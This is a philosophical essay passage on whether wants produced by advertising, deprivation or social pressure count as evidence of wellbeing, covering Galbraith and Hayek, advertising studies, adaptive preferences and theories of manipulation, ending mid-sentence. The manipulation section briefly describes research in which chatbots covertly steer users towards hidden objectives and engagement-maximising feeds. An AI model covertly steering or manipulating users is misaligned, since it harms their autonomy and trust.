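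Hayek also objected that calling wants the "fruits" of production suggests, without quite claiming, that producers determine what people want. Every producer tries to influence consumers, but so do his rivals, and consumers also learn from one another. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, but he thought no producer could.

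The later history of General Motors supports Hayek on this point. In 1967 Galbraith argued that the company's designs set the fashion because it made about half of all American cars. By 2005 its share of the American market was less than half what it had been when Galbraith wrote, as the economist David Henderson points out in a profile of Galbraith for Econlib. General Motors evidently could not make people go on wanting its cars. But a buyer who gives up a Chevrolet for a Toyota still wants a car, so the decline does not show whether the industry as a whole had made people want cars, or want a new one every few years.

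Galbraith's point about inference holds even if no single producer is in control. In his story, it makes no difference to the man whether one demon torments him or twenty rival demons do. But Marcuse's charge that somebody imposed the want is harder to support if many firms compete and none of them intends the overall result.

Hayek's reply therefore defeats the cruder claim, but Galbraith's point about inference survives. Suppose a girl's teacher makes her want to read *Emma*, and she reads it and is glad. We think the teacher did her good because the book gave her a pleasure, and perhaps an understanding of people, that she would otherwise have missed, and not just because it relieved a craving the teacher had caused. A car manufacturer can offer the same kind of reason, for instance that the car lets the worker visit his mother. But then he is defending the car by its use, as Galbraith's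 argument requires.

The surviving part of Galbraith's argument does not show, as he wanted it to, that producing more private goods was no longer urgent. If welfare "may be the same" at a higher level of production, it may also be greater. Hayek took Galbraith to be arguing for more government services in place of private goods, but people learn to want parks and public libraries too, so the dependence effect casts as much doubt on those wants as on the desire for cars. Hayek adds that people who spend unwisely may still have important needs. He remembered Europeans who went without enough food in order to dress respectably, and their choice did not show that they had no use for a larger income.

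### When the origin of a want matters

People commit the genetic fallacy when they reject a claim, or call a thing worthless, merely because of where it came from. Suppose a man's horoscope warns him about bridges, and he concludes that a particular bridge is unsafe. He has no good reason for his belief, but the bridge may still be unsafe, and an engineer would have to inspect it to find out. Similarly, the fact that an advertisement made the worker want a car does not show that the car is bad for him.

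But the origin of the want can show that his wanting the car is poor evidence that it is good for him, if the same process would have made him want it even if it wasn't. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is useless even when the temperature happens to be 20, because it would give the same reading at any other temperature.

Suppose half of the men in the worker's position would benefit from a new car. A campaign makes 80% of those who would benefit want one, and 80% of those who would not. Half of the men who want a car would then benefit from it, the same share as among all the men, so we can't use the want to tell who would benefit. Now suppose instead that the men each borrow a friend's car for a week, after which 80% of those who would benefit want one and 20% of the others do. Of the men who want a car, 80% would benefit. The want came from outside in both cases, but only in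 the second is it good evidence that a man would benefit.

Most real influences fall somewhere between these two. If the campaign persuades 80% of the men who would benefit from a car and 60% of the others, about 57% of the men who want one would benefit. Wanting a car is then weak evidence that a man would benefit from it, so an observer should give it less weight than usual but not ignore it.

This test separates Hayek's examples better than the question of whether a want is innate. A pupil who tries Trollope and is bored will probably stop reading him, so a lasting taste for Trollope suggests the reader gets something from him. A neighbour's recommendation of a boiler is also informative, since the neighbour has used it through a winter. Seeing a neighbour's new car is not informative in this way if it creates a want only by making one's own car look shabby, because it would do that even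 if the new car were no better.

Trying a product is not always a reliable check. Smokers, for example, try cigarettes and keep buying them. Some purchases, such as a house or a funeral, also give buyers little chance to learn from their mistakes.

Advertisers can reply that their process is sensitive to what is good for people. In a Texas A&M (2022) account of his research, the marketing scholar David Griffith gives the example of a dandruff shampoo, whose manufacturer wants to reach people with dandruff because advertising to anyone else wastes money. This is a fair point about shampoo, but a firm gains by finding people who will buy, whether or not they will benefit. The two groups are the same only if buyers are good judges of the product. Compulsive gamblers, for example, are a casino's best customers, even though gambling harms them.

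### How much television advertising sells

Galbraith inferred the power of advertising largely from what firms spent on it. Its effect on sales is harder to measure, because firms advertise most where and when they expect to sell most. Ice cream advertising and sales both rise in summer, and would do so even if the advertising had no effect.

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, dealt with this problem for 288 large American brands of packaged goods, such as soft drinks. They compared weekly sales in 12,671 stores with television advertising in each local market from 2010 to 2014. Firms buy most advertising slots in bulk and well in advance, and cannot always get the week or city they want, so some of the variation in advertising is close to accidental. The researchers isolated this variation by controlling for season, national trends and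 lasting differences between stores. They got nearly the same results when they compared counties on either side of the borders between television markets.

The effects were small. For the median brand, 1% more advertising raised current and later sales by about 0.014%. The mean was 0.023%, and two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the same relation holds for larger changes, a median brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1% more. By contrast, Shapiro and colleagues estimated that a 1% price cut raised the median brand's sales by about 1.6%. Surveys of earlier published studies had put the average effect of advertising at over 0.15%, more than six times the mean Shapiro and colleagues found, perhaps because researchers publish large effects more readily than small ones. In randomised experiments on 141 brands in the 1980s, the average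 for established products was 0.05%.

Firms also seem to advertise too much. For more than 80% of the brands, an average week's advertising cost more than it brought in, and only about a third of the brands recovered the cost of their whole advertising schedule. The researchers suggest that managers may believe too readily in advertising, or may fear for their careers if somebody shows that their campaigns lose money. This weakens Galbraith's inference that advertising must be powerful because firms spend so much on it. American firms spent $66 billion on television advertising in 2019, but firms can spend such sums without getting much in return.

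The findings are evidence against the view that a firm can make people want whatever it sells. They are weaker evidence about wants in general, for three reasons. Nearly all the brands were established, and people who have known a cola since childhood may have little left to learn from another advertisement for it. The study also measured changes around the usual amount of advertising, so it cannot show what people would want if there had never been any. Most importantly, it measured the sales of individual brands. If every detergent manufacturer tells people that their shirts are not white enough, the campaigns may have little net effect on each brand's sales but still make everybody worry about their shirts.

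### East Germans and West German advertisements

A study of wants in general would have to compare people who grew up with advertising and people who did not. The division of Germany came close to providing this comparison. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but the signal did not reach the north-eastern and south-eastern corners of the country, where about a tenth of the population lived. East German television carried no advertising until shortly before reunification in 1990. West German advertisers were not targeting East Germans, who could not buy the goods, so expected sales cannot explain which East Germans saw the advertisements.

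Bursztyn and Cantoni (2016), in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, used household surveys to compare what both groups bought once the shops were well stocked. They found no significant difference in total spending or saving. But households that had been able to watch West German television spent more on the kinds of goods it had advertised. For each extra minute a day of advertising that a category had received in the 1980s, they spent 1.5% more on it. By 1998 this difference had disappeared.

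Advertising had therefore shifted people's wants between whole categories of goods, not just between brands. Bursztyn and Cantoni count the result on total spending against Galbraith, because it gives no sign that advertising makes people want to consume more overall. That result is the best evidence here on the question, but income limits how much people can spend. A family that wants a car and a holiday, and can pay for only one of them, spends no more than a family that wants only the car, though it may be less content.

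There are two possible explanations for why the effect had disappeared by 1998. Hayek would presumably have said that people tried the goods and found out what they liked. But West German television had reached every part of the former East Germany by 1990, so the families who had grown up without the advertisements may have since been influenced by them as well.

### Advertising and satisfaction with life

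In the example of the worker and his car, the answer depended on how much dissatisfaction the campaign caused, which sales cannot measure. Some researchers have therefore looked at how satisfied people say they are. In *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction*, Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues (2019) compared national advertising spending with the satisfaction reported by slightly over 900,000 people in 27 European countries between 1980 and 2011. They followed each country over time and allowed for income, unemployment and anything that affected all countries in the same year.

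Satisfaction tended to be lower in the years after advertising rose. They calculated that doubling a country's advertising goes with a 3% drop in satisfaction, or 0.09 points on a four-point scale. That is about half the gap they found between married and unmarried people, and a quarter of the gap between the unemployed and others. Changes in satisfaction did not predict later changes in advertising, which makes it less likely that unhappiness led to more advertising.

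Michel and colleagues do not claim to have shown strict causation, and some of their results fit their hypothesis poorly. The negative link came from newspapers and magazines. The estimate for television was positive, though not statistically distinguishable from zero, which is odd if advertising works by showing people desirable lives. When they split the period in two, both estimates were negative but neither was statistically significant. They reply that smaller samples give less precise results and that the estimates were fairly stable. But advertising spending varied only by country and year, so the study has much less information about advertising than one would expect from 900,000 interviews.

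Later work found the opposite. *A Longitudinal Examination of the Relationship Between National-Level Per Capita Advertising Expenditure* (Wiles, Janani and colleagues, 2023) followed 76 countries from 2006 to 2019 and found that people were more satisfied with their lives when advertising spending per head was higher. Experiments on individuals suggested that advertising helps by making people less uncertain about what to buy. The researchers also found that advertising can make people more materialistic, and that the overall link can turn negative depending on culture, income and inequality. Griffith and his colleagues also found a positive correlation across 34 countries over nine years, and according to Texas A&M it was weaker where governments regulated advertising loosely.

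These results are hard to choose between because they cover different countries and mostly different years. National figures are also easy to misread. If a recession is coming, firms may cut their advertising and people may grow gloomy, so advertising and mood would fall together even if advertising had no effect on mood. All three teams tried to allow for economic conditions, but they still disagree about the direction of the link, and none gives a firm figure to replace the worker's 10 points.

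A randomised experiment avoids this problem. For nine years, Facebook showed no advertisements in the newsfeeds of a random group of users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) asked 53,083 people, some from that group and some who saw advertisements as usual, how much money they would want for giving up Facebook. The method gave people a reason to answer honestly. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), they reported a median price of $31.95 a month and could rule out a reduction of more than 10% due to advertisements. Four of the seven authors worked at Meta, which owns Facebook.

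The experiment measured how much users valued Facebook, and advertisements might make people less content without changing that value. A man who sees an advertisement for a new car in his newsfeed and becomes ashamed of his own will probably blame his car, and he would still ask the same price to give up Facebook. To test Galbraith's idea, the researchers would have to ask both groups what they want to buy and how happy they are with what they already own.

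## Preferences that adapt to deprivation

Marcuse and Galbraith thought rich societies make people want too much. Deprivation can have the opposite effect, because people who go without something for long enough may stop wanting it, even if nobody manipulated them or intended the change. They may then say they have enough when they do not, and an observer who takes their word for it will do nothing to help them.

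### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster modeled adaptive preferences on the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster was arguing against a form of utilitarianism, the view that a society should satisfy people's wants as far as it can. If a farmer then fenced off the vineyard, this view would imply that the fox loses nothing, because he no longer wants grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for the fence. If everyone's wants adapted this completely, any policy would satisfy them, and a government could not use them to choose between policies.

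Elster did not object to people changing their aims on purpose, as a Stoic or a Buddhist may do by working for years at wanting less. He called this "character planning". The fox's taste changes without his noticing, through a process he did not choose, so Elster thought the new taste should not guide social choices. The philosopher Luc Bovens argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that the planner ends up with coherent preferences and the fox does not. The fox presumably still likes sweet fruit, and he has learned only that these grapes are out of reach.

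The philosopher David Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes the fox's mistake differently. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to want the belief but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the fox has a reason to wish he did not want the grapes, since wanting them is painful, but the pain has nothing to do with how they taste. Enoch still thinks that adapting is often wise, and that people living under oppression may need to do it to survive.

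People also change their wants because they have learned something, so Elster needed ways to tell learning from adaptation. Martha Nussbaum (2000), in *Women and Human Development*, discusses two of his tests. The first is whether the change reverses when circumstances do. A man who always prefers whichever of the city or the country he currently lives in has adapted. If he had learned something from living in both, he would probably keep his preference when he moved. Similarly, if the fox wants the grapes again once the vine sags within his reach, he had only adapted. The second test is whether the person is free to do otherwise. If a man wants to stay in his village and is free to leave, necessity cannot have shaped his preference.

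Neither test helps much with people who have been poor all their lives. We can't see whether a want returns until the option is available again, and even then the want may not return. A man who left school at eight to herd goats may turn down free lessons at sixty, although he would have loved school if he had stayed. The freedom test can rule out that a preference is adaptive but cannot confirm it. If the villager cannot leave, he may have talked himself into wanting to stay, or he may just love the place.

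Settling for second best is also easily mistaken for adaptation. Enoch imagines a teenager who would rather be a composer than a philosopher, and rather a philosopher than a lawyer. She finds that she lacks the talent to compose and takes up philosophy. Her ranking is the same as before, so she has not adapted. She would have an adaptive preference only if she persuaded herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could write great music.

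### Widows who did not complain

The best-known evidence comes from a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health conducted in 1944 in Singur, a rural area near Calcutta, just after the great Bengal famine. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, and Amartya Sen later used them to argue against utilitarianism. According to Nussbaum, 45.6% of the widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows, and no widow chose "indifferent". Yet Indian widows tended to be particularly badly off in health and nutrition. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction with it. A utilitarian who relied on complaints would therefore send help to the widowers.

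If Sen is right, the widows' answers carried almost no information about their health. Suppose half of the widows were in poor health, including every widow who complained. Of every 1,000 widows, 975 said they were well, and 475 of those were in poor health. A widow who said she was well therefore had a 49% chance of being in poor health, compared with 50% for all widows.

But the survey results have other possible explanations. Sen contrasted the widows' answers with what is generally true of widows, which does not show how ill these particular women were. They may also have been younger than the widowers. Jensen reports in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* that about 55% of Indian women aged sixty and above are widows, while only about 15% of the men are widowers, partly because husbands are on average six years older than their wives. If couples in Singur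 had a similar age gap, women there probably lost their spouses at a younger age than men did, and younger people tend to have fewer ailments.

Or the widows may have known that they were ill. Nussbaum notes that oppressed women often say one thing in front of their oppressors and another to people they trust. A widow who depended on her in-laws for food might not have wanted to complain to an official, in which case she had adapted only her answers, not her wants. The men may also account for part of the gap. Nussbaum suggests that people who are used to being looked after can feel unusually discontented when that care stops.

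Sen later pointed to the same pattern across Indian states. People in Kerala live much longer than people in Bihar but report far more illness. Some of the difference arises because Kerala has more old people and more doctors to diagnose them. Still, a government that relied only on reported illness would send nurses to Kerala when Bihar needs them more.

This is good evidence that people's reports of their own health can mislead, but weaker evidence that deprivation changes what people want, because a widow who calls her health good may still want a doctor.

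### Formation, content and injustice

Elster's example of an adaptive preference is a fox that stops wanting grapes it cannot reach. Later writers also apply the term to people who never wanted something because they grew up without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, for example, defines adaptive preference formation as unconscious accommodation to oppressive social conditions. These writers disagree about what makes such preferences suspect.

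Elster thought adaptive preferences were suspect because of the way they form, but Nussbaum thinks this condemns too many of them. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and like most children with such plans, she dropped the idea. Short people give up on professional basketball. Elster's account seems to make these new preferences suspect, because the people did not plan the change and were never free to be stars. Yet they are usually better off for having changed. Elster also had in mind the subjects of feudal lords, who did not aspire to political equality. According to Nussbaum, their resignation was bad because human beings have a right to equality, unlike stardom.

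She therefore judges a preference by what it is a preference for. She has drawn up a list of central capabilities, things that every government should make it possible for people to do or be, such as being well nourished and safe from violence. People may choose not to use these capabilities, as when someone with plenty of food fasts. But a government must still provide food to people who have got used to hunger, because their being unable to get enough to eat matters in itself, whether or not they mind.

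Nussbaum visited a village in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, where the women were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they had apparently felt no anger about their conditions and had not thought of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local authorities, demanding water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered together, "We are cleaner now." This is not ideal evidence, because the women were answering as a group to a visiting American professor, and critics accuse programmes like this one of brainwashing women. But Nussbaum says the women would not choose to go back, which by Elster's test makes the change look more like learning than adaptation.

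Deprivation can also strengthen a desire. The philosopher Richard Brandt discussed a man who had grown up fatherless during the Depression and later became rich. He was so anxious to save for his old age that he bought second-hand clothes and ate stale bread, which made his family unhappy. Brandt called such desires exaggerated and expected them to weaken once a person understood their cause. Nussbaum replies that nobody can call a desire for money exaggerated without some view of how much money is worth wanting. A critic who claims to look only at the history of a desire may therefore also be relying on a judgement about its content.

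The philosopher Serene Khader complains that Nussbaum relies on striking examples and never defines an adaptive preference clearly. Under Khader's own 2011 definition, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, and if the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing and would probably give it up in better ones. Khader wants development workers to treat such a preference as a reason to talk with the person, who may have a good explanation for it.

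Enoch rejects judging preferences by their content alone, for two main reasons. First, if someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preferences with good ones, the new preferences would still not be fully her own. Second, a preference with bad content can be a person's own. Many women in conservative societies go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. Enoch imagines a woman who does the same out of pure love, in a society where nobody expects it of her. He sees no failure of autonomy in her choice, and concludes that the other women's choices are suspect because an unjust social order produced them.

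On his criterion, a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice to the person shaped it in the right way. The fox's distaste for grapes doesn't meet this condition, because nobody wronged him. If he had been entitled to the grapes and someone had taken them away, his resulting distaste would be less than fully autonomous.

The words "in the appropriate way" exclude accidents. Suppose a kidnapper locks a man for years in a room that contains little except a piano, and the man comes to love playing it. The crime is part of the history of his preference, but its injustice had nothing to do with his taste for the piano, so he can keep playing with a clear conscience. Enoch admits that he has no exact account of the difference. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, depending on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played. He thinks that if a demanding theory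 of justice implies that few of our preferences are fully autonomous, the problem is with our politics rather than his theory.

### Jayamma's wages

Jayamma, one of the women Nussbaum writes about, worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She did not protest. At home her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She thought this was how things were, and did not waste energy getting upset about what she could not change. If the owner of the kiln told a labour inspector that his wages were fair because Jayamma accepted them, should the inspector discount her acceptance?

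It is unclear how Elster's account applies to Jayamma. Nussbaum does not mention Jayamma ever wanting equal pay, so Jayamma may have had no such desire to give up. Because she is not free to earn a man's wage, the inspector cannot rule out that necessity shaped her attitude, but he has not shown that it did. To find out, he would have to make the kiln offer equal pay and see whether she then wanted it.

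If he follows Nussbaum, he can discount Jayamma's acceptance of her low wage at once, because women have a right to seek work on equal terms with men, even if some are content without that right. Under Khader's definition, he would first have to know whether the wage keeps her below basic flourishing, for instance because she eats too little, and whether she would want more if her circumstances improved.

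Enoch's criterion is met only if the kiln wrongs her and that wrong produced her acceptance. If she wants no better because she has seen women underpaid all her life, her acceptance is not fully her own. But if she keeps quiet because the foreman sacks troublemakers, her wants have not adapted, and the inspector has learned about the foreman rather than about what she wants.

The verdicts are further apart in simpler cases:

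| Case | How the preference formed (Elster) | What it is for (Nussbaum) | Whether injustice caused it (Enoch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short man no longer wants to play professional basketball | Discount, if he changed without noticing | Accept | Accept |
| Villagers have never had clean water, through nobody's fault, and do not miss it | Unclear, since they gave up no want | Discount | Accept |
| A teacher lies to a girl about her musical talent, and she comes to prefer philosophy | Discount, if she changed without noticing | Accept | Discount |

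The critics disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Enoch asks whether a preference is the person's own, and Nussbaum asks whether it is a good basis for a country's constitution. Injustice cannot be the whole test of what the villagers need, because dirty water makes people ill even if nobody is to blame for it. But a list of basic needs would miss the complaint of the girl who was lied to. She may have a good life as a philosopher and still be right that her teacher took a decision away from her.

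### Bargains among bad options

A person can accept a bad arrangement because she has thought about it and the alternatives are worse. The philosopher Uma Narayan objects to portraying women in other cultures as prisoners or dupes of patriarchy. In her view, women who wear a veil, like women who wear make-up, are often "bargaining with patriarchy". They comply because the consequences of refusing would be too severe, and they use what freedom they have to get something in return. Khader makes a similar point about women who appear to neglect themselves. A wife who gives her husband the larger share of the food may be as hungry as anyone, but judge that she needs his goodwill more than a second helping because she could lose her home without it.

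Enoch discusses John Stuart Mill's case of a woman who agrees to become a Mormon man's third wife. Whether her preference is adaptive depends on her alternatives. If refusing would have meant staying single in a community that stigmatises single women, or leaving and giving up everyone she knows, her choice may be perfectly rational and no sign of adaptation. Her preference is adaptive if she would still choose to be a third wife when she could have an equal marriage without facing that stigma or losing the people she knows.

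But her choice does not justify the options she had. Although she consented to being a third wife rather than staying single, she did not consent to a community that offers women nothing else. Jayamma's employer makes the mistake of treating her acceptance of low pay as a justification for it. She may have agreed to it because the alternative was no pay, which is no evidence that she thought it was fair.

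Vasanti, another of the women in Nussbaum's book, stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought all along that the abuse was bad, though a neighbour might have concluded from her staying that she did not mind. She also thought that women had to put up with abuse, and for some of that time she still hoped to have children. After she eventually left, she earned a small income making eyeholes for the hooks on sari tops. Her brothers lent her money for another machine, but she disliked depending on them and repaid them with a bank loan that SEWA, a women's organisation, helped her get (Nussbaum 2012).

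Vasanti's story supports Narayan's point, since she had wanted the violence to end long before she left. It also partly supports Nussbaum, who says that Vasanti did not at first see herself as having a right not to be abused. She learned that later, and went on to help other battered women report their cases to the police. So a woman can make a reasonable bargain and still ask for less than she is owed.

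Anyone who wants to discount a preference of this kind has to find out what the person was choosing between and what she would choose if she had a better option. If she took the best of several bad options, her choice is good evidence of how she ranks them and shouldn't be discounted. Enoch warns that it will be very hard to know whether she did this or adapted her preferences to her circumstances, and that the inquiry might itself be morally unacceptable. An official who questioned a wife about her marriage while her husband's family listened would get a worthless answer and might put her in danger.

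### Disabled people who say they are content

Many disabled people say that their lives are good, and some say that they would not want a cure. Others often reply that these people have merely adapted to their disability. Elizabeth Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objects that this reply assumes what it is supposed to prove. We say that the fox in the fable deceived himself because we assume that the grapes were sweet. Similarly, a critic who calls a deaf woman's contentment adaptive assumes that deafness is bad for her, which she denies.

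A critic may say it is common sense that being disabled is worse than not being disabled. *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?* (Marsh, 2019) quotes Barnes's reply that most people in the 1950s thought it common sense that being gay was less good than being straight, and that Europeans in the 1200s probably thought the same about being female. If a gay man said in 1955 that he was happy, people might well have told him that he was making the best of a misfortune. Some disabled people are also better placed to judge than their critics. For example, a man who lost his sight at thirty has lived both with and without it, which most people who doubt him have not.

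The Singur widows also said that they were well, and it seems right to doubt them. But they were reporting on their health, which a doctor can examine, and a widow would hardly dispute that malnutrition is bad for her. The blind man is reporting on how well his life is going. A doctor can confirm that he cannot see, but he never denied that. To discount his testimony, a critic needs evidence, apart from his blindness, that his life is going badly, such as evidence that he has lost his friends or wakes every morning in despair.

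This objection is strongest against judging preferences by their content. Nussbaum's list includes being able to use the senses, so a blind woman who says she misses nothing may seem wrong by definition. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, offers a way to keep much of the list while avoiding this result. She separates preferences that are a poor guide to a person's well-being from those that are a poor guide to just policy, and holds that only the first kind is irrational. The blind woman may be right that sight would add nothing to her life, but her contentment would not excuse a council for printing ballot papers she could not read.

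People can also be content with their circumstances and still prefer different ones. Enoch mentions research on people with colostomies, an operation that redirects waste through the abdomen into a bag. Patients with permanent colostomies were happier than they had expected to be, and happier than patients with temporary ones, but they would still have preferred to live without a colostomy. It would be a mistake to assume that they were miserable, or to infer from their happiness that they did not want the operation reversed.

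Social pressure can also distort preferences in the other direction. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes a patient who consents to risky surgery. Films, novels, school lessons and her parents have taught her that only productive lives are valuable, and her illness will soon stop her doing the kind of work she considers productive. If critics may discount a disabled person's contentment because of how it arose, they must be equally ready to discount this patient's dread of disability, and perhaps their own.

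## Which kinds of influence count as manipulation

A critic who discounts a preference has to say what was wrong with the influence that produced it. The most common answer is manipulation, which philosophers usually distinguish from rational persuasion and coercion. Suppose a wife wants her husband to turn down a job in another city. If she shows him what rents are like there, she is persuading him. If she threatens to burn his books, she is coercing him. Manipulation could include hinting that his new colleagues dislike him, bringing up his frail mother whenever he mentions the job, or sulking for a week.

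Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) lists ten manipulative tactics, including charm, exaggeration, nagging and emotional blackmail. It is hard to say what they have in common. If manipulation were any influence other than argument and coercion, it would include dressing smartly for a job interview, which can sway the interviewer but gives little evidence of what the applicant is like on other days. Philosophers and lawyers have therefore proposed narrower definitions.

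### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They consider all manipulation hidden influence, meaning the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Suppose a shopping app detects that a girl buys make-up when she feels ugly, and shows her advertisements on evenings when her messages sound unhappy. If she knew this, she could take it into account and wait until morning, but she cannot because she thinks she saw the lipstick by chance.

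Defining manipulation as hidden influence does not easily cover tactics that people use openly. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor what he wants. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) makes the same objection using guilt trips. He adds that hidden influence is not always manipulation, since a patient may not notice what a nurse does for him during an operation.

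Defenders of the definition can reply that open pressure is never manipulation. If a man cannot resist a guilt trip, it is coercion, and if he can resist but gives in, he has made his own choice, perhaps for a bad reason. Klenk grants that this clearly separates manipulation from coercion, which a theory that allows open manipulation must do in some other way. But it misclassifies many cases. A man who cancels a fishing trip because his wife is sulking could have gone, so she has not coerced him, and it would be strange to say that she only gave him a bad reason.

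It is also unclear what has to be hidden. A smoker who sees a diseased lung on a cigarette packet knows that the government wants him to stop, but he may not know how disgust affects his decisions. If the label counts as hidden influence until he understands this, so does almost all influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective the user does not know about. This definition suits experiments in which researchers secretly give a chatbot something to promote. But it would also let a platform weaken a charge of manipulation by announcing that its feed maximises viewing time, even if its users scrolled for just as long.

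### Too little reflection

In 2016 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. He and the economist Richard Thaler had earlier introduced the "nudge", a subtle influence that steers people towards better choices without forcing them. Some nudges look manipulative by his definition. Patients seem more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die, so a surgeon who picks the first wording to get their consent is relying on something other than their judgement of the operation.

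Defenders of nudges say that the surgeon has to use some wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He cannot help bumping into people, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. A surgeon who wants to avoid the charge of manipulation could give both figures, although one still has to come first.

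The problem with Sunstein's definition is the word "sufficiently". A swindler may give an investor forged accounts and urge him to study them for a week. The investor reflects a great deal, but the swindler has still manipulated him. Sunstein could reply that reflection on false figures is not sufficient, but he would then need to explain why. The word is also a problem if it means "as much as morality requires". A negotiator who tricks a kidnapper into releasing a child may have engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as morality requires, yet the negotiator has clearly manipulated him, and was right to. It would be better to ask how much reflection the decision calls for, which is more when buying a house than when buying chewing gum, and to leave open whether it was justified to engage less than that.

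Sunstein doubts that any precise definition can capture the ordinary idea of manipulation. In a 2025 book, he proposes a legal right against some forms of it and argues that an approximate definition is good enough for that purpose.

### Mistakes and pressure

Noggle argued in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person's attention should go to what matters for the choice. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago gives Othello a false belief about his wife and a jealousy that nothing she has done justifies.

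Philosophers disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle's early account uses the manipulator's own ideals. On this account, a campaigner who sincerely believes that a vaccine is deadly does not manipulate parents when she frightens them with photographs of sick children, but a cynic who shows them the same photographs does. Other philosophers use an objective standard. Under that standard, a sincere teacher who passes on a mistake might count as manipulating her pupils, unless the definition also includes a condition about her intentions.

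A secret influence can also improve someone's judgement. Suppose a man's brother arranges for friends to mention their gambling losses whenever the man is near, and the man comes to see his own losses clearly. Susser and his colleagues would count this as manipulation because the brother hid the plan. It is not manipulation on Noggle's early account, because the man's beliefs and feelings now fit the facts better.

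Pressure is harder for Noggle to explain. A mother who buys a phone to stop the nagging may have no false beliefs or unsuitable emotions. In 2025 he revised the theory so that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, which include acting against one's better judgement. The revised theory covers the mother if she gives in while thinking she ought to hold out, but not if she calmly decides that a quiet house is worth $300, though in that case perhaps she was not manipulated.

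### Indifference to reasons

The other definitions mainly concern what happens to the target. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) instead defines manipulation by how the influencer chose the method: an influence is manipulative if it aims at some goal and the influencer did not choose the method out of a wish to show the target good reasons. He discusses a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks such arguments will win, and who would lie if lies worked better. Klenk thinks she is manipulating the voters even though everything she tells them is true.

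This also lets him deal with influence that nobody intends. The function of YouTube's "watch next" feature is to keep people watching, and it selects whatever does so. It might offer someone an extremist video regardless of whether they have any reason to watch it.

Taken literally, though, the definition means that a father who sings his baby to sleep is manipulating the baby, because he picks the song that works and is not trying to show the baby reasons for sleeping. Klenk admits that keeping his definition from becoming too broad is a challenge, particularly for AI systems that generate text. The politician's case raises a different problem. She may have wronged the voters, but they responded to sound arguments, so nobody has grounds to discount the preferences they formed. To judge whether a preference is good evidence, an observer has to look at how the influence worked on the person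 as well as at the influencer's attitude.

### A teacher, a perfume, a guilt trip and a feed

The table applies the definitions to four cases. Their authors discuss only some of these, so several of the verdicts are inferences.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Faulty mental states (Noggle, 1996) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
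| A teacher instils a love of music | No | No, if pupils can later question it | No, if she thinks the music deserves it | No, if she chose her methods to show what is good in it |
| An advertiser links perfume with sex | Unclear: the advertisement is open, its effect may not be | Yes | Yes, if the advertiser thinks the desire unfounded | Yes |
| A partner openly uses guilt | No | Depends on how much room it leaves to think | Yes, if the partner thinks the guilt is undeserved | Yes, if the partner uses it only because it works |
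| A feed learns what keeps a user scrolling | Yes, if somebody intended it | Mostly yes | Unclear, since nobody need have judged the user's state faulty | Yes |

The teacher's influence need not count as manipulation under any of the four definitions. Her pupils did not reflect before they came to love Schubert, but Hayek was right that people learn most of their tastes from others, and pupils who go on to hear other music can change their minds. There would be a stronger case for calling her influence manipulation if she played them only Schubert and mocked anyone who liked jazz.

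The perfume advertisement is a less clear case of manipulation than it seems. Hardly anyone believes that a scent will make strangers fall in love with them, so the advertiser may not have created a false belief. And if everybody has seen the campaign, they do associate the bottle with love, so a man who gives it to his girlfriend gets something for his money. The philosopher Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very rarely manipulates its audience. But the association would sell a bad perfume as well as a good one, so the wish to buy it is poor evidence that the buyer will like the smell.

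Whether it is manipulative to make the man feel guilty depends largely on what he has done. If he forgot their daughter's birthday, he ought to feel guilty, and a partner who reminds him is giving him a reason to apologise. If he wants to spend one evening a month visiting a friend, a partner who reproaches him in the same way is exaggerating the offence. Only the hidden-influence view implies that neither case is manipulation, because he knows exactly what his partner is doing in both.

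The feed needs more explanation. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified formula for how social media platforms rank posts, with P standing for probability:

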